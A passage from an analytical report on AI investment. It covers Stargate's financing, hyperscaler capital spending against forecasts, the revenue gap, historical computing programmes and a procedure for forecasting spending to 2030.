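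Musk's claim was therefore accurate in January 2025 but of little use for predicting what happened next. The original partners did not need to have $500 billion upfront, because Oracle could borrow, developers could find other investors and OpenAI could pay rent later. People who took the announcement at face value correctly expected several enormous data centres, but they were wrong about who would pay and how soon $100 billion would be invested. They also had no way to know which sites would be kept.

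### Capex rose faster than the forecasts

Stargate is part of a wider boom. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the yearly totals in the table below. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

To compare these totals with analysts' expectations, the table estimates the expected figures for 2024 and 2025 by adding 20 percent to the previous year's total. Goldman Sachs reported in late 2025 that analysts had begun both years expecting growth of about 20 percent. For 2026, The Next Web (2026) cites a January consensus of about $485 billion, although IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) had in December 2025 already reported forecasts above $600 billion. The estimates do not all cover the same companies, so the last column is approximate.

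| Year | Capex | Growth | Expected at the start of the year | Result above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | Not available | Not available |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | About $185 billion | 30% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | About $289 billion | 44% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% | $485–600 billion | 30–60% |

In January, analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 implied growth of 17 percent. They had predicted almost the same growth in each of the previous two years and missed by a wide margin both times. By July they had raised their 2026 forecast to about $730 billion.

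The research firm TrendForce uses a broader count, which adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In October 2026 it expected the nine to spend $957 billion that year, 106 percent more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That implies about $465 billion in 2025 and a rise of about $492 billion in one year.

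### How much of the rise bought more computing?

Some of the extra money went to higher prices. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which only three companies make, and a shortage let them charge more. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026. If the other components' cost stayed the same, the total component cost rose by about 30 percent (48 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.30). Part of that increase bought larger and faster memory, which makes a chip more useful.

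A rough estimate for 2026 assumes that more expensive components raised server prices by 15 percent that year, about half of the two-year increase. Epoch AI attributes about 60 percent of the lifetime cost of an AI data centre to servers. If capex splits similarly, the nine companies spent about $574 billion on servers that would have cost $499 billion at the previous year's prices. The $75 billion difference is 15 percent of the year's rise in capex.

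The true share could be higher, since shortages continued after May. In October TrendForce raised its growth forecast for the following year by ten percentage points, and 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) lists the main reasons as more expensive servers, scarce components and suppliers that wanted payment in advance, none of which adds chips. But even if server prices had risen by 40 percent, that would explain only a third of the increase in spending in 2026, so most of the extra money still bought more equipment.

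### From cash flow to bonds and leases

Until recently the big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, could pay for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that capital spending would take 92 percent of the American hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41 percent in 2023. At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though operating cash flow rose 30 percent.

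Epoch AI measured the trend from quarterly reports by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023 their combined capex had grown about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent. The ratio of capex to cash flow had therefore grown by a factor of about 1.38 a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At that rate, starting from Jefferies' figure of 41 percent in mid-2023, this ratio would reach 100 percent in about 2.8 years, in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's own fit puts that point in the third quarter of 2026.

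The date when capex overtakes cash flow varies widely between companies. On the trend, Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was about to, while Microsoft would not until 2028. The date for the companies combined falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the starting point used. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation and not a full forecast, because the new data centres might bring in more cash. Jefferies' figure of 92 percent fits the trend fairly well. If the ratio of capex to cash flow rose through the year and averaged 92 percent, it could have passed 100 percent in the second half.

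A company that spends all its cash flow on equipment can still be profitable. Suppose it earns $100 billion in cash and spends it all on servers that last five years. Its accountants charge only $20 billion of the cost against that year's profit. If it does the same every year, the charge grows to $100 billion by the fifth year. All five companies were still profitable in 2026, but they had yet to deduct much of the cost of the boom from their profits.

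To keep spending, the companies turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, The Decoder reports. The companies also used large leases, according to FactSet (2026). In a lease, another investor pays for the building and the cloud company pays rent for years, so very little appears in its capex at the start. In October 2025, Meta agreed to sell 80 percent of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, and then lease it back. (Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks.) Because of such deals, the capex figures understate how much the companies have promised to pay.

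The Ohio campus shows how much risk suppliers will accept to make these deals possible. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the financing, and will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons its lease and nobody else wants the campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that if SB Energy has to sell, Nvidia would pay any shortfall up to $105 billion. That is about 13 times the total of Lucent's customer loans in the fibre boom. Nvidia pays nothing if the campus succeeds, but it would owe the money at a time when demand for its chips was weak.

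### Is money about to run out?

In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI computing, using Anthropic's data centres as the example. A month later, Jim Fontanelli of Arete, a stock research firm, told an industry conference that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

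They may both be right, because Hutcheson was writing about the near future and Fontanelli about several years. Investors did supply the money in 2026, including to Oracle, the weakest of the large companies. Fontanelli may have underestimated the gap. If his total covers 2026 to 2028, it averages $600 billion a year, which is no more than the four companies were already on course to spend in 2026. Income from AI could close some of the gap. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) makes this point about Epoch AI's projection too, noting that Microsoft's AI business had reached $37 billion a year after growing 123 percent.

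Four companies need to find $600 billion by 2028. They will probably find it if lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing, but would have much more trouble if that expectation changed. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that revenue at the same four grew 16.5 percent in 2025 while their capex grew 60 percent. Lenders therefore have to judge whether the equipment will earn enough to repay its cost.

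### The revenue gap

David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, had asked this in 2023 and again in June 2024. His second estimate has three steps:

1. Nvidia was on course to sell about $150 billion of data-centre chips a year.
2. Chips are roughly half the cost of a data centre, so the total cost was about $300 billion.
3. The companies that sell AI services want to keep half of their revenue after paying for computing, so they needed $600 billion in revenue.

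Cahn generously assumed the industry might earn $100 billion, which left a gap of $500 billion. *AI Capex Arms Race* puts that revenue at $50 to $100 billion.

That same month Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of stock research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to spend in the coming years. He doubted that costly technology could profitably replace cheap labour. Neither man predicted that spending would stop soon, and Cahn expected AI to create a great deal of value but many investors to lose money. Capex tripled between 2024 and 2026, contrary to the forecast of an imminent fall that a reader could easily have drawn from either argument.

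By Cahn's method, the gap between required and actual AI revenue had roughly doubled to about $1 trillion by late 2026. About 75 percent of hyperscaler capex that year was for AI, by the IEEE blog's estimate, which comes to $583 billion of Vanguard's total. Doubling that, as in Cahn's last step, gives a revenue requirement of almost $1.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $118 billion a year by late 2026, although this was more than Cahn had allowed for the whole industry.

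But his method requires too much revenue too soon. Equipment bought in one year earns money over several. If servers last five years, $600 billion of lifetime revenue means $120 billion a year. When companies buy the same amount every year, five years' worth of equipment is running at once, and the required revenue is again $600 billion a year. When purchases are growing fast, most of the equipment is new, and today's revenue can reasonably be much lower.

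The same arithmetic works for the whole boom. Vanguard's totals for 2023 to 2025 add up to $811 billion. If 75 percent of that was for AI, which is probably too high for the earlier years, the equipment needs to bring in about $243 billion a year for five years. The two laboratories' revenue covers almost half of that. Adding the 2026 purchases raises the requirement to about $476 billion a year, and the laboratories' revenue covers a quarter of it, although many of the chips bought in 2026 were not yet in use. Google and Meta also earn money from AI in search and advertising, but outsiders cannot measure it well. Microsoft's $37 billion cannot simply be added to the laboratories' revenue, because some of it comes from renting computers to OpenAI.

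If the sceptics expected revenue to stay small, they were wrong, but their doubt about payback is still reasonable because AI revenue would have to grow two- to fourfold and then stay at that level for years. *AI Capex Arms Race* raises another danger, that the cost of running AI models falls so fast that chips lose their value before their owners have written them off. In late 2026 The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices. OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing, although Anthropic's had not.

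### Could only a government pay?

By 2026, Amazon alone was planning $200 billion of capital expenditure in one year. Forecasters had once assumed that the largest AI projects would need a state, and in 2018 Ryan Carey put the limit for one training run at $20 billion for a company and $200 billion for the US government. Amazon's spending covers equipment for many customers rather than one training run, but it shows that a company can spend as much as Carey thought a government could.

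Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made a bolder set of forecasts in June 2024 in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. Three of them were for 2026:

| Forecast for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About $500 billion a year invested in AI | $583 billion by Vanguard's count, or $718 billion by TrendForce's, if 75 percent was for AI |
| A training cluster of about 1 gigawatt, with a million H100-class chips | Abilene was due to reach this size in the third quarter, but had at most 0.6 gigawatts in April |
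| About $100 billion a year in AI revenue at a large technology company by the middle of the year | Microsoft's AI business was at $37 billion |

His spending forecast was much more accurate than those of analysts who forecast one year at a time, and if anything it was too low. He was too optimistic about revenue at the established technology companies. He also expected the US government to take charge of building the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, for reasons of national security, and it is too early to judge that prediction. Unlike those who believed only a state could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, he thought private companies could finance one.

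In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation. Berg and Ho estimated that such a project, with $122 billion to $244 billion a year, could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. The project would need about 27 million H100-class chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

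The hyperscalers' capex in 2026 was already more than three times the larger budget, and about $583 billion of it was for AI. Berg and Ho had assumed that a government would mainly take over computing that companies were buying anyway. They calculated that pooling it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as before, and that the government could use emergency powers to get electricity sooner. A state could concentrate chips that companies spread across many rival projects, but it would not need to supply most of the money.

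No government is known to have funded an AI project on that scale by December 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, which is about 2 percent of what TrendForce expected nine companies to spend in 2026 alone. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in the order, but it relies mainly on existing laboratories and yearly budgets. The American government has helped Stargate in other ways. The Ohio campus will stand partly on federal land, and the Department of Energy is working with the developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX invests public money in Stargate, but as a shareholder that expects a return.

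### Verdict on the two arguments

Stargate has raised much of its funding, but mostly through Oracle's fundraising and from developers and suppliers, rather than from the company announced in January 2025. At the last reliable count, builders had completed only a small part of the project. OpenAI trained a leading model at the Abilene site, which met the site's technical aim. It is unknown whether investors in Stargate or the wider build-out will recover their money.

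The cost-based argument failed to predict spending. Analysts were wrong three years in a row, and the companies passed every limit based on Apollo or the Manhattan Project without government funding. Cahn's version, which compared the cost with future revenue, was more useful. It could not show when investors would stop, but it did show how much the industry would have to earn. By late 2026 the industry was still earning well under half that amount.

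The funding-based argument correctly predicted that companies would build a great many data centres. It was much less reliable for any particular plan, as OpenAI's changing totals and the lost expansion at Abilene show. A signed lease was better evidence than an announcement that a plan would go ahead, and a building with working chips was better still.

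## What the cases imply for forecasting AI investment

In every case from SAGE to Stargate, somebody built at least part of the planned system. Far fewer programmes met the aim that justified their funding, and only two, the System/360 and AlexNet, have almost certainly repaid it. In the table, "not tested" means the price was too low to test a cost-based argument, and a dash means the payer was not seeking a financial return.

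| Case | Payer | Hardware | Cost-based prediction | Funding-based prediction | Funded | Built | Succeeded | Paid back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | US Air Force | Custom | Too expensive to approve: wrong | A finished network: right, at half the size | Yes | At half size | Partly | – |
| System/360 | IBM | Custom | Too risky for one company: wrong | A successful product: right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
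| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | Custom | Not tested | Leadership in computing: wrong | About half, in yen | Yes | Speed target only | – |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | Mostly custom | Not tested | Machine intelligence: wrong | Yes, slowly | Partly | No | – |
| Thinking Machines | Investors and DARPA | Custom, then commodity | Cheaper machines would come: right | Success: half right | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Probably not |
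| ASCI Red | US Department of Energy | Commodity processors | A teraflop for $30–40 million by 1995: a year early | Success: right | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fibre networks | Private investors | Standard fibre | Too many networks to fund: wrong | Networks: right; profits: wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Human Brain Project | EU and partners | Supercomputers | Not tested | A simulated brain: wrong | 61% | Platform only | No | – |
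| AlexNet | No programme budget | Commodity | Affordable, like thousands of other projects | No money, so no result: wrong | No programme | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Largest training runs since 2018 | AI companies | AI chips | Slower growth: right; level spending: wrong | Budgets would stay small: wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Donors, then investors | AI chips | A charity could not pay: right | 2015 pledge: wrong; later rounds: mostly right | 13% of pledge, most of later sums | Yes | Not yet | Unknown |
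| Anthropic | Investors, then customers | AI chips | Too expensive for a start-up: wrong | Larger models: right | Yes | Yes | So far | Early investors, on paper |
| Stargate and the cloud companies | Companies and lenders | AI chips | Spending would level off: wrong | Data centres: right; particular sites: unreliable | Partly | Partly | At Abilene | Unknown |

The table leaves out proposals that never found backers. An Epoch AI essay on AI investment mentions one such proposal, Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Anyone who argued that the plan cost too much to be funded would have been right.

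### Five possible predictors

Fear of a rival often came before funding. The Air Force feared Soviet bombers, IBM feared its competitors, Congress feared Japan and Microsoft feared Google. The Human Brain Project is a counterexample, since it won its grant with no obvious rival. Fear also did not improve the results of Strategic Computing. In 2026, fear of rivals helps explain why the cloud companies keep raising their budgets, but because they all fear one another, it cannot be used to predict which of them will do well.

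An existing use for a project seems to matter more than its funder's hope of profit. A funder who expects a return has a reason to check whether anyone wants the product, and IBM and the investors in Anthropic did back products that customers wanted. But the fibre investors also expected a return, and most of them lost their money because they trusted a false figure for demand. ASCI Red's funder wanted no return but had simulations waiting to run, and the project succeeded.

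OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money in stages, and each stage produced a model that people could try. The Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project also had stages, but they missed their main scientific aims. Staged funding helps only if each stage tests for what the funder ultimately wants and a bad result can stop the next payment.

Commodity hardware explains why ASCI Red was cheap and why two students could train AlexNet. The System/360 is a counterexample, because IBM designed and made its own circuit modules for it. IBM sold enough computers to spread the design cost. Nvidia is in a similar position in 2026. Its data-centre chips are no longer repurposed video-game chips, but AI companies buy them in enormous numbers. Sales volume is therefore a better predictor than a chip's original market. Companies that buy high-volume chips can still fail, as several supercomputer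 companies that used standard microprocessors did.

The last candidate predictor is a method that improved with scale before the large sums arrived. OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's error from runs that cost a few thousand dollars, which was better technical evidence than any other case had before its main spending. Improvement with scale does not guarantee that the investment pays back, however. In fibre, better optics made the glut worse. What improves also has to be close to what customers will pay for. The Fifth Generation's machines became faster with more processors, but few people wanted faster logical inference.

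### How little 13 cases can prove

All five predictors have exceptions, and even one without exceptions would be suspect in such a small sample. If eight cases have a clear outcome, a predictor no better than a coin toss will still be right in at least seven of them 3.5 percent of the time. Testing five such predictors against four different outcomes gives 20 chances of a match that close. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one such match would be about 51 percent.

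The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because the five predictors come from the same cases that are supposed to test them. The cases in the table also overlap. IBM built the computers for two of them, DARPA helped fund two, Congress funded Strategic Computing partly because of the Fifth Generation, and the last four all belong to one boom. The table may contain no more than eight independent pieces of evidence, which is enough to suggest questions about a new programme but not to estimate how likely each answer is.

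### Were the 1980s programmes simply too early?

Computers in the 1980s may have been too slow for AI. If so, that decade's programmes would have failed whoever paid for them, however they were staged and whichever chips they used, and most of the predictors would be unnecessary. Commodity AI hardware and scaling laws would look like good predictors only because they came later, when computers were fast enough.

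Computer vision provides good evidence for this. By 2010, $1,000 of graphics cards had a peak speed about 30 times DARPA's highest estimate of what its autonomous vehicle would need for vision, and driverless cars eventually worked. Speech recognition also improved with faster computers and more data.

Slow hardware explains the failures of the reasoning programs much less well. Nobody has turned the Fifth Generation's logic programs or DARPA's large rule sets into general intelligence by running them on modern machines. The Human Brain Project began a year after AlexNet, with far better computers than anyone had in 1983, and still fell short. SAGE and the System/360 worked despite very slow hardware because their tasks suited the computers of the time.

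The 1980s programmes had aims that were too early and methods that were wrong, and a forecaster could not have told these two problems apart by looking at the budget. Their failures are therefore weak evidence against the AI spending of 2026, which pays for methods that already work, but stronger evidence against any new programme whose main aim still depends on a discovery.

### Sixty percent growth cannot last

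TrendForce expects capex at the nine cloud companies it tracks to grow another 60 percent in 2027, from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper. The table extends that growth rate to 2030 and compares the resulting capex with world output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts output at $126.3 trillion in 2026, $131.9 trillion in 2027 and $158.4 trillion in 2031. If output grows steadily from 2027 to 2031, it will be about $151 trillion in 2030.

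The fourth column shows a hypothetical path in which growth slows to 40, 25 and then 15 percent. The last column shows the analysts' consensus from Vanguard, which starts lower because it counts a different group of companies.

| Year | Capex with 60% growth | Share of world output | Capex if growth slows | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.96 trillion | 0.8% | $0.96 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
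| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 1.2% | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | 1.8% | $2.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.9 trillion | 2.7% | $2.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.3 trillion | 4.1% | $3.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

If capex grows 60 percent a year, its share of world output rises about 1.53-fold annually. That share would pass 100 percent in 2038, so the growth rate must fall before then. A slightly different starting point would not change this result. The IMF's October estimate of 2026 output was just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

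Growth will probably slow much sooner than 2038. Five North American companies account for nearly 90 percent of the nine companies' spending, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If that share holds, the five would spend about $5.6 trillion in 2030, equal to 17 percent of America's GDP in 2026. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives peaks of 1.2 percent of GDP for the American telecoms boom in 2000 and 6.6 percent for the housing boom in 2005. The AI boom has already passed the telecoms peak, and the housing peak isn't a limit either. But going far beyond the housing peak within four years would take workers, power and credit from much of the rest of the economy.

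On the slowing path, yearly spending triples even as its growth rate drops by three-quarters, so the calculation does not show that spending will fall. It also does not give a date for the slowdown. A forecaster who expected "the end of the AI boom" because 60 percent growth was unsustainable would be right that growth would slow, but would miss the increase in spending, which matters more to investors.

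It is unclear whether growth in AI capex has started to slow. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports growth of 85 percent in 2024 and estimates 76 percent for 2026, while Vanguard's totals show growth rising from 56 to 87 percent over the same period. The two series cover different spending, so a forecaster testing for a slowdown has to choose one in advance and keep to it.

### More dollars or more computing?

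Part of the forecast growth comes from rising memory prices. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would account for 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Applied to the October totals, these shares imply that memory spending would rise from $450 billion to $1.04 trillion, while other spending would fall slightly, from $507 billion to $490 billion.

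Gartner (2026) expects memory makers' sales to all customers to "surpass $1 trillion" in 2027. If that forecast and TrendForce's share were both right, the nine companies would buy almost all the world's memory that year, leaving next to none for phones and PCs. That is hard to believe, so TrendForce's share is probably too high or Gartner's total too low.

The direction is more certain. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90 percent in 2027 but shipments only about 36 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average server would then cost about 41 percent more, partly because machines are faster and partly because of shortages and advance payments to suppliers.

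The same data suggest that higher prices contributed more to the growth in capex in 2026 than Epoch AI's figures for chip components implied. TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270 percent during the year. If memory cost twice as much on average as in 2025, a cautious assumption, higher prices alone added about $225 billion to capex, nearly half of the year's increase.

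Gartner's figures also allow a rough check on the 60 percent forecast. Gartner expects worldwide chip sales to grow from $1.6 trillion in 2026 to $1.9 trillion in 2027. It expects the share going to AI data centres to rise from 36.5 percent in 2026 to 53 percent by 2030. If that share rises evenly, sales of chips for AI data centres will grow by about a third in 2027. Capex can grow faster than that for a while, because it also covers buildings, power equipment and deposits. But the gap is large, and Gartner may have published before the companies last raised their spending plans.

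### The outlook for 2027

TrendForce forecasts a total of more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, while *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), from the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, forecasts more than $1.3 trillion. Most of the difference comes from which companies they count. Both include the same five American companies, but TrendForce adds four Chinese companies and S&P adds SpaceX. Without the Chinese companies, TrendForce's forecast is about $1.4 trillion. The similarity between the forecasts is only limited support for either one, because both rely on what the companies tell investors.

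*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) predicts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The companies haven't given totals yet, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase.

Earlier forecasts for these years were far too low:

- In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave the total in its title for eight companies. By May 2026, with ByteDance added, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had $830 billion, and the October figure was $957 billion.
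- Earlier in 2026, S&P expected five companies to reach $1 trillion a year only by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.
- Moody's expected six companies to spend $600 billion in 2027, according to Connect CRE's *Moody’s*. Four of those six are on course to spend at least $720 billion in 2026.

Raising every new forecast to correct for this could overcorrect, because forecasters have already partly adjusted for their mistakes. In October 2025 TrendForce expected growth of about 24 percent in the following year, and in October 2026 it expected 60 percent. If its 2027 forecast rose as much as its 2026 forecast did, the total would end at about $2.8 trillion. The chip figures leave much less room for another increase that large, unless it comes from prices.

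Some investors, by contrast, have begun to lower their forecasts. In November 2026 Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said that data centre spending up to 2030 might be $3 to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion projected earlier. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, points out that this is still a great deal of money. But if it covers the four years from 2027, it comes to $0.75 to $1 trillion a year, which means no growth. The analysts' consensus for the same years totals $4.6 trillion. The IMF also assumes in its October forecasts for the world economy that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

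Thoelcke contrasts Link's remark with results from companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave said it was "largely sold out through 2027" and that prices for its older chips had risen 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. Oracle was using 97.9 percent of its GPUs and renewing expired contracts at a 20 percent premium. These statements conflict with the reports of unsold servers and falling rental prices in late 2026. CoreWeave and Oracle have an interest in describing a shortage, but they publish audited accounts, and CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent in a year. For 2027, their order books seem better evidence than a general feeling that spending has gone too far.

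### A $200 billion supercomputer by 2030

Forecasts for a single site are easier to test than forecasts for the whole industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built since 2019. Each year, the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. If these trends continue, the largest supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The building would add about $90 billion.

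The trend has held so far. It implied that a system in June 2026 would use about 600 megawatts and cost about $14 billion. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's Abilene site had about two-thirds of that power in the spring and cost slightly more than $14 billion.

A lack of money is unlikely to stop the $200 billion machine. Even if capex stays near $1.2 trillion a year, as the consensus predicts, the hardware would take only a sixth of one year's spending, and its owner could spread the purchase over several years. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle. They thought 2 gigawatts would likely be feasible in 2028, but 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

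The campus that OpenAI has leased in Pike County, Ohio, would have about 4.4 gigawatts in 2030, half of what the trend requires, if it grew evenly from 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 to about 8 in 2032. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would still cost about $170 billion, including the buildings. The dollar forecast could therefore be nearly right even if the power forecast is too high by a factor of two. Developers can also link several sites for one training run, which makes the size of any single campus less important.

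### Longer lead times

The Epoch AI essay that mentions Altman's $7 trillion plan gives another reason to expect slower growth. A larger investment takes longer to turn into a working system:

| Investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
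| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. (The "trillion-dollar cluster" is all the computing one laboratory uses, not necessarily a single site.) That growth is slightly less than two tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would move the date only to 2032. But investors are likely to wait for the results of one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate, and Epoch AI arrives at about 2035.

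The argument depends on investors waiting, and in 2026 many did not. At the end of September, Google's parent company had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. OpenAI and Anthropic had each made commitments of a similar size. OpenAI's spending on computing was on course to triple in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI's essay expected to slow down. Epoch AI lists other ways the argument might be wrong. Builders can hurry, as xAI did when it finished its first large data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI also suggests at one point that the delay might be only four months per tenfold increase.

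Nobody can order a chip factory in 2029 and use its chips in 2030. This delay probably moves the trillion-dollar cluster to after 2030, but 2035 is a guess that depends on how patient investors are. Companies can avoid part of the delay by committing early, as the fibre companies did, which is riskier because they must choose the size of the next stage before they know what the last one earned.

Spending on the largest models could keep growing for a while after total AI spending slows. OpenAI and Anthropic still use a minority of the world's AI computing, but Epoch AI notes that their share has been growing and expects this to continue for only a few years. A forecast of total capital spending is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of the largest training run, at least until about 2030.

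### A forecasting procedure

The forecaster should first write down the companies, year and outcome the forecast covers, and whether it is about dollars or computing. The best evidence to use depends on how far ahead that year is.

**Orders and trends are a sensible basis for forecasts one year ahead.** At the start of 2026, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend at least $640 billion, including an outside estimate for Microsoft. That was about 12 percent below their latest plans, while the analysts' consensus from the same month was more than a third too low. For the nine companies in 2027, TrendForce's forecast of $1.5 trillion is a sensible starting point, with a range of perhaps $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion. The lower end would mean 25 percent growth, and the upper end would match the growth rate in 2026.

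The reason for a change in spending plans matters as much as its size. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. That cut moves spending from one year to the next and isn't evidence about demand. Orders can also make demand look stronger than it is. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought that some customers had bought early to avoid price rises, which would make later orders weaker.

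Forecasts two to four years ahead should use revenue, credit, power and chip supply. Extrapolation becomes dangerous over this period because small differences in growth produce very different totals. One chief executive has said that AI spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030, according to Advisor Perspectives. That would take growth of 43 percent a year from the 2026 level of $957 billion. If spending stayed at that level, the 2030 figure would be about $1 trillion. A range of $1 to $4 trillion is wide, but nobody in this field has shown the knowledge needed to justify a narrower one.

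Revenue is the most useful of the four limits. Under the same assumptions as the payback estimate for data centres bought up to 2026, all purchases from 2026 to 2030 would require AI revenue of about $1.6 trillion a year on the consensus path and $4.5 trillion with 60 percent growth. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn all of it by 2030, their combined revenue would need to grow 1.9-fold a year from late 2026 in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. Google, Meta and others will earn part of it, so the two companies would need less growth than this. But even if spending stays level, AI revenue must grow very fast for several more years.

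Credit determines how long companies can wait for that revenue. The four largest companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending over the year to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it covers to spend more than they take in during 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029. The DESK reports that American cloud companies issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. KBRA's *AI Credit* warns that the companies have also signed large leases that have not started yet.

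The supply of power and chips limits how much companies can build, and spending more raises that limit only slowly. In a separate study of what is technically possible by 2030, Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chip manufacturing second. It thought a developer could add a lot of power within three to five years of deciding to pay for it. Companies therefore have to decide by 2027 on most of the extra supply for 2030, and an outsider can look for signs of these decisions in permits, turbine orders and construction sites.

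**Forecasts should discount announced funding.** Across five pledges from the cases, the share paid or firmly agreed ranged from 13 to 89 percent, with a median of about half. The pledges came from OpenAI's first donors, Nvidia, the Japanese government, the Human Brain Project's sponsors and Microsoft. Five examples support only a rough starting discount, and a signed contract or a building under construction deserves a much smaller one.

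The discount applies to headline sums that several parties have promised for future years. It should not apply to a rich company's budget for the current year, since the cloud companies have usually spent more than they first planned. Estimates of what a fixed project will cost should be raised rather than discounted, as the SAGE case shows.

**Funding and success need separate forecasts.** In an invented example, a new data-centre project has an 80 percent chance of raising its money, a 90 percent chance of being completed if it does, a 95 percent chance of working once complete and a 50 percent chance of repaying its investors if it works. The project then has a 72 percent chance of being completed, a 68 percent chance of working and a 34 percent chance of repaying its investors. A forecaster could therefore be confident that the project will be built and still expect investors to lose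 money. If a programme depends on a scientific discovery, its chance of working once complete would be much lower, and a larger budget would be little reason to raise that estimate.

Each of these estimates should change when new evidence arrives. S&P Global recommends watching how many businesses adopt and pay for AI, the supply of chips and the companies' own spending plans. The table adds more specific observations:

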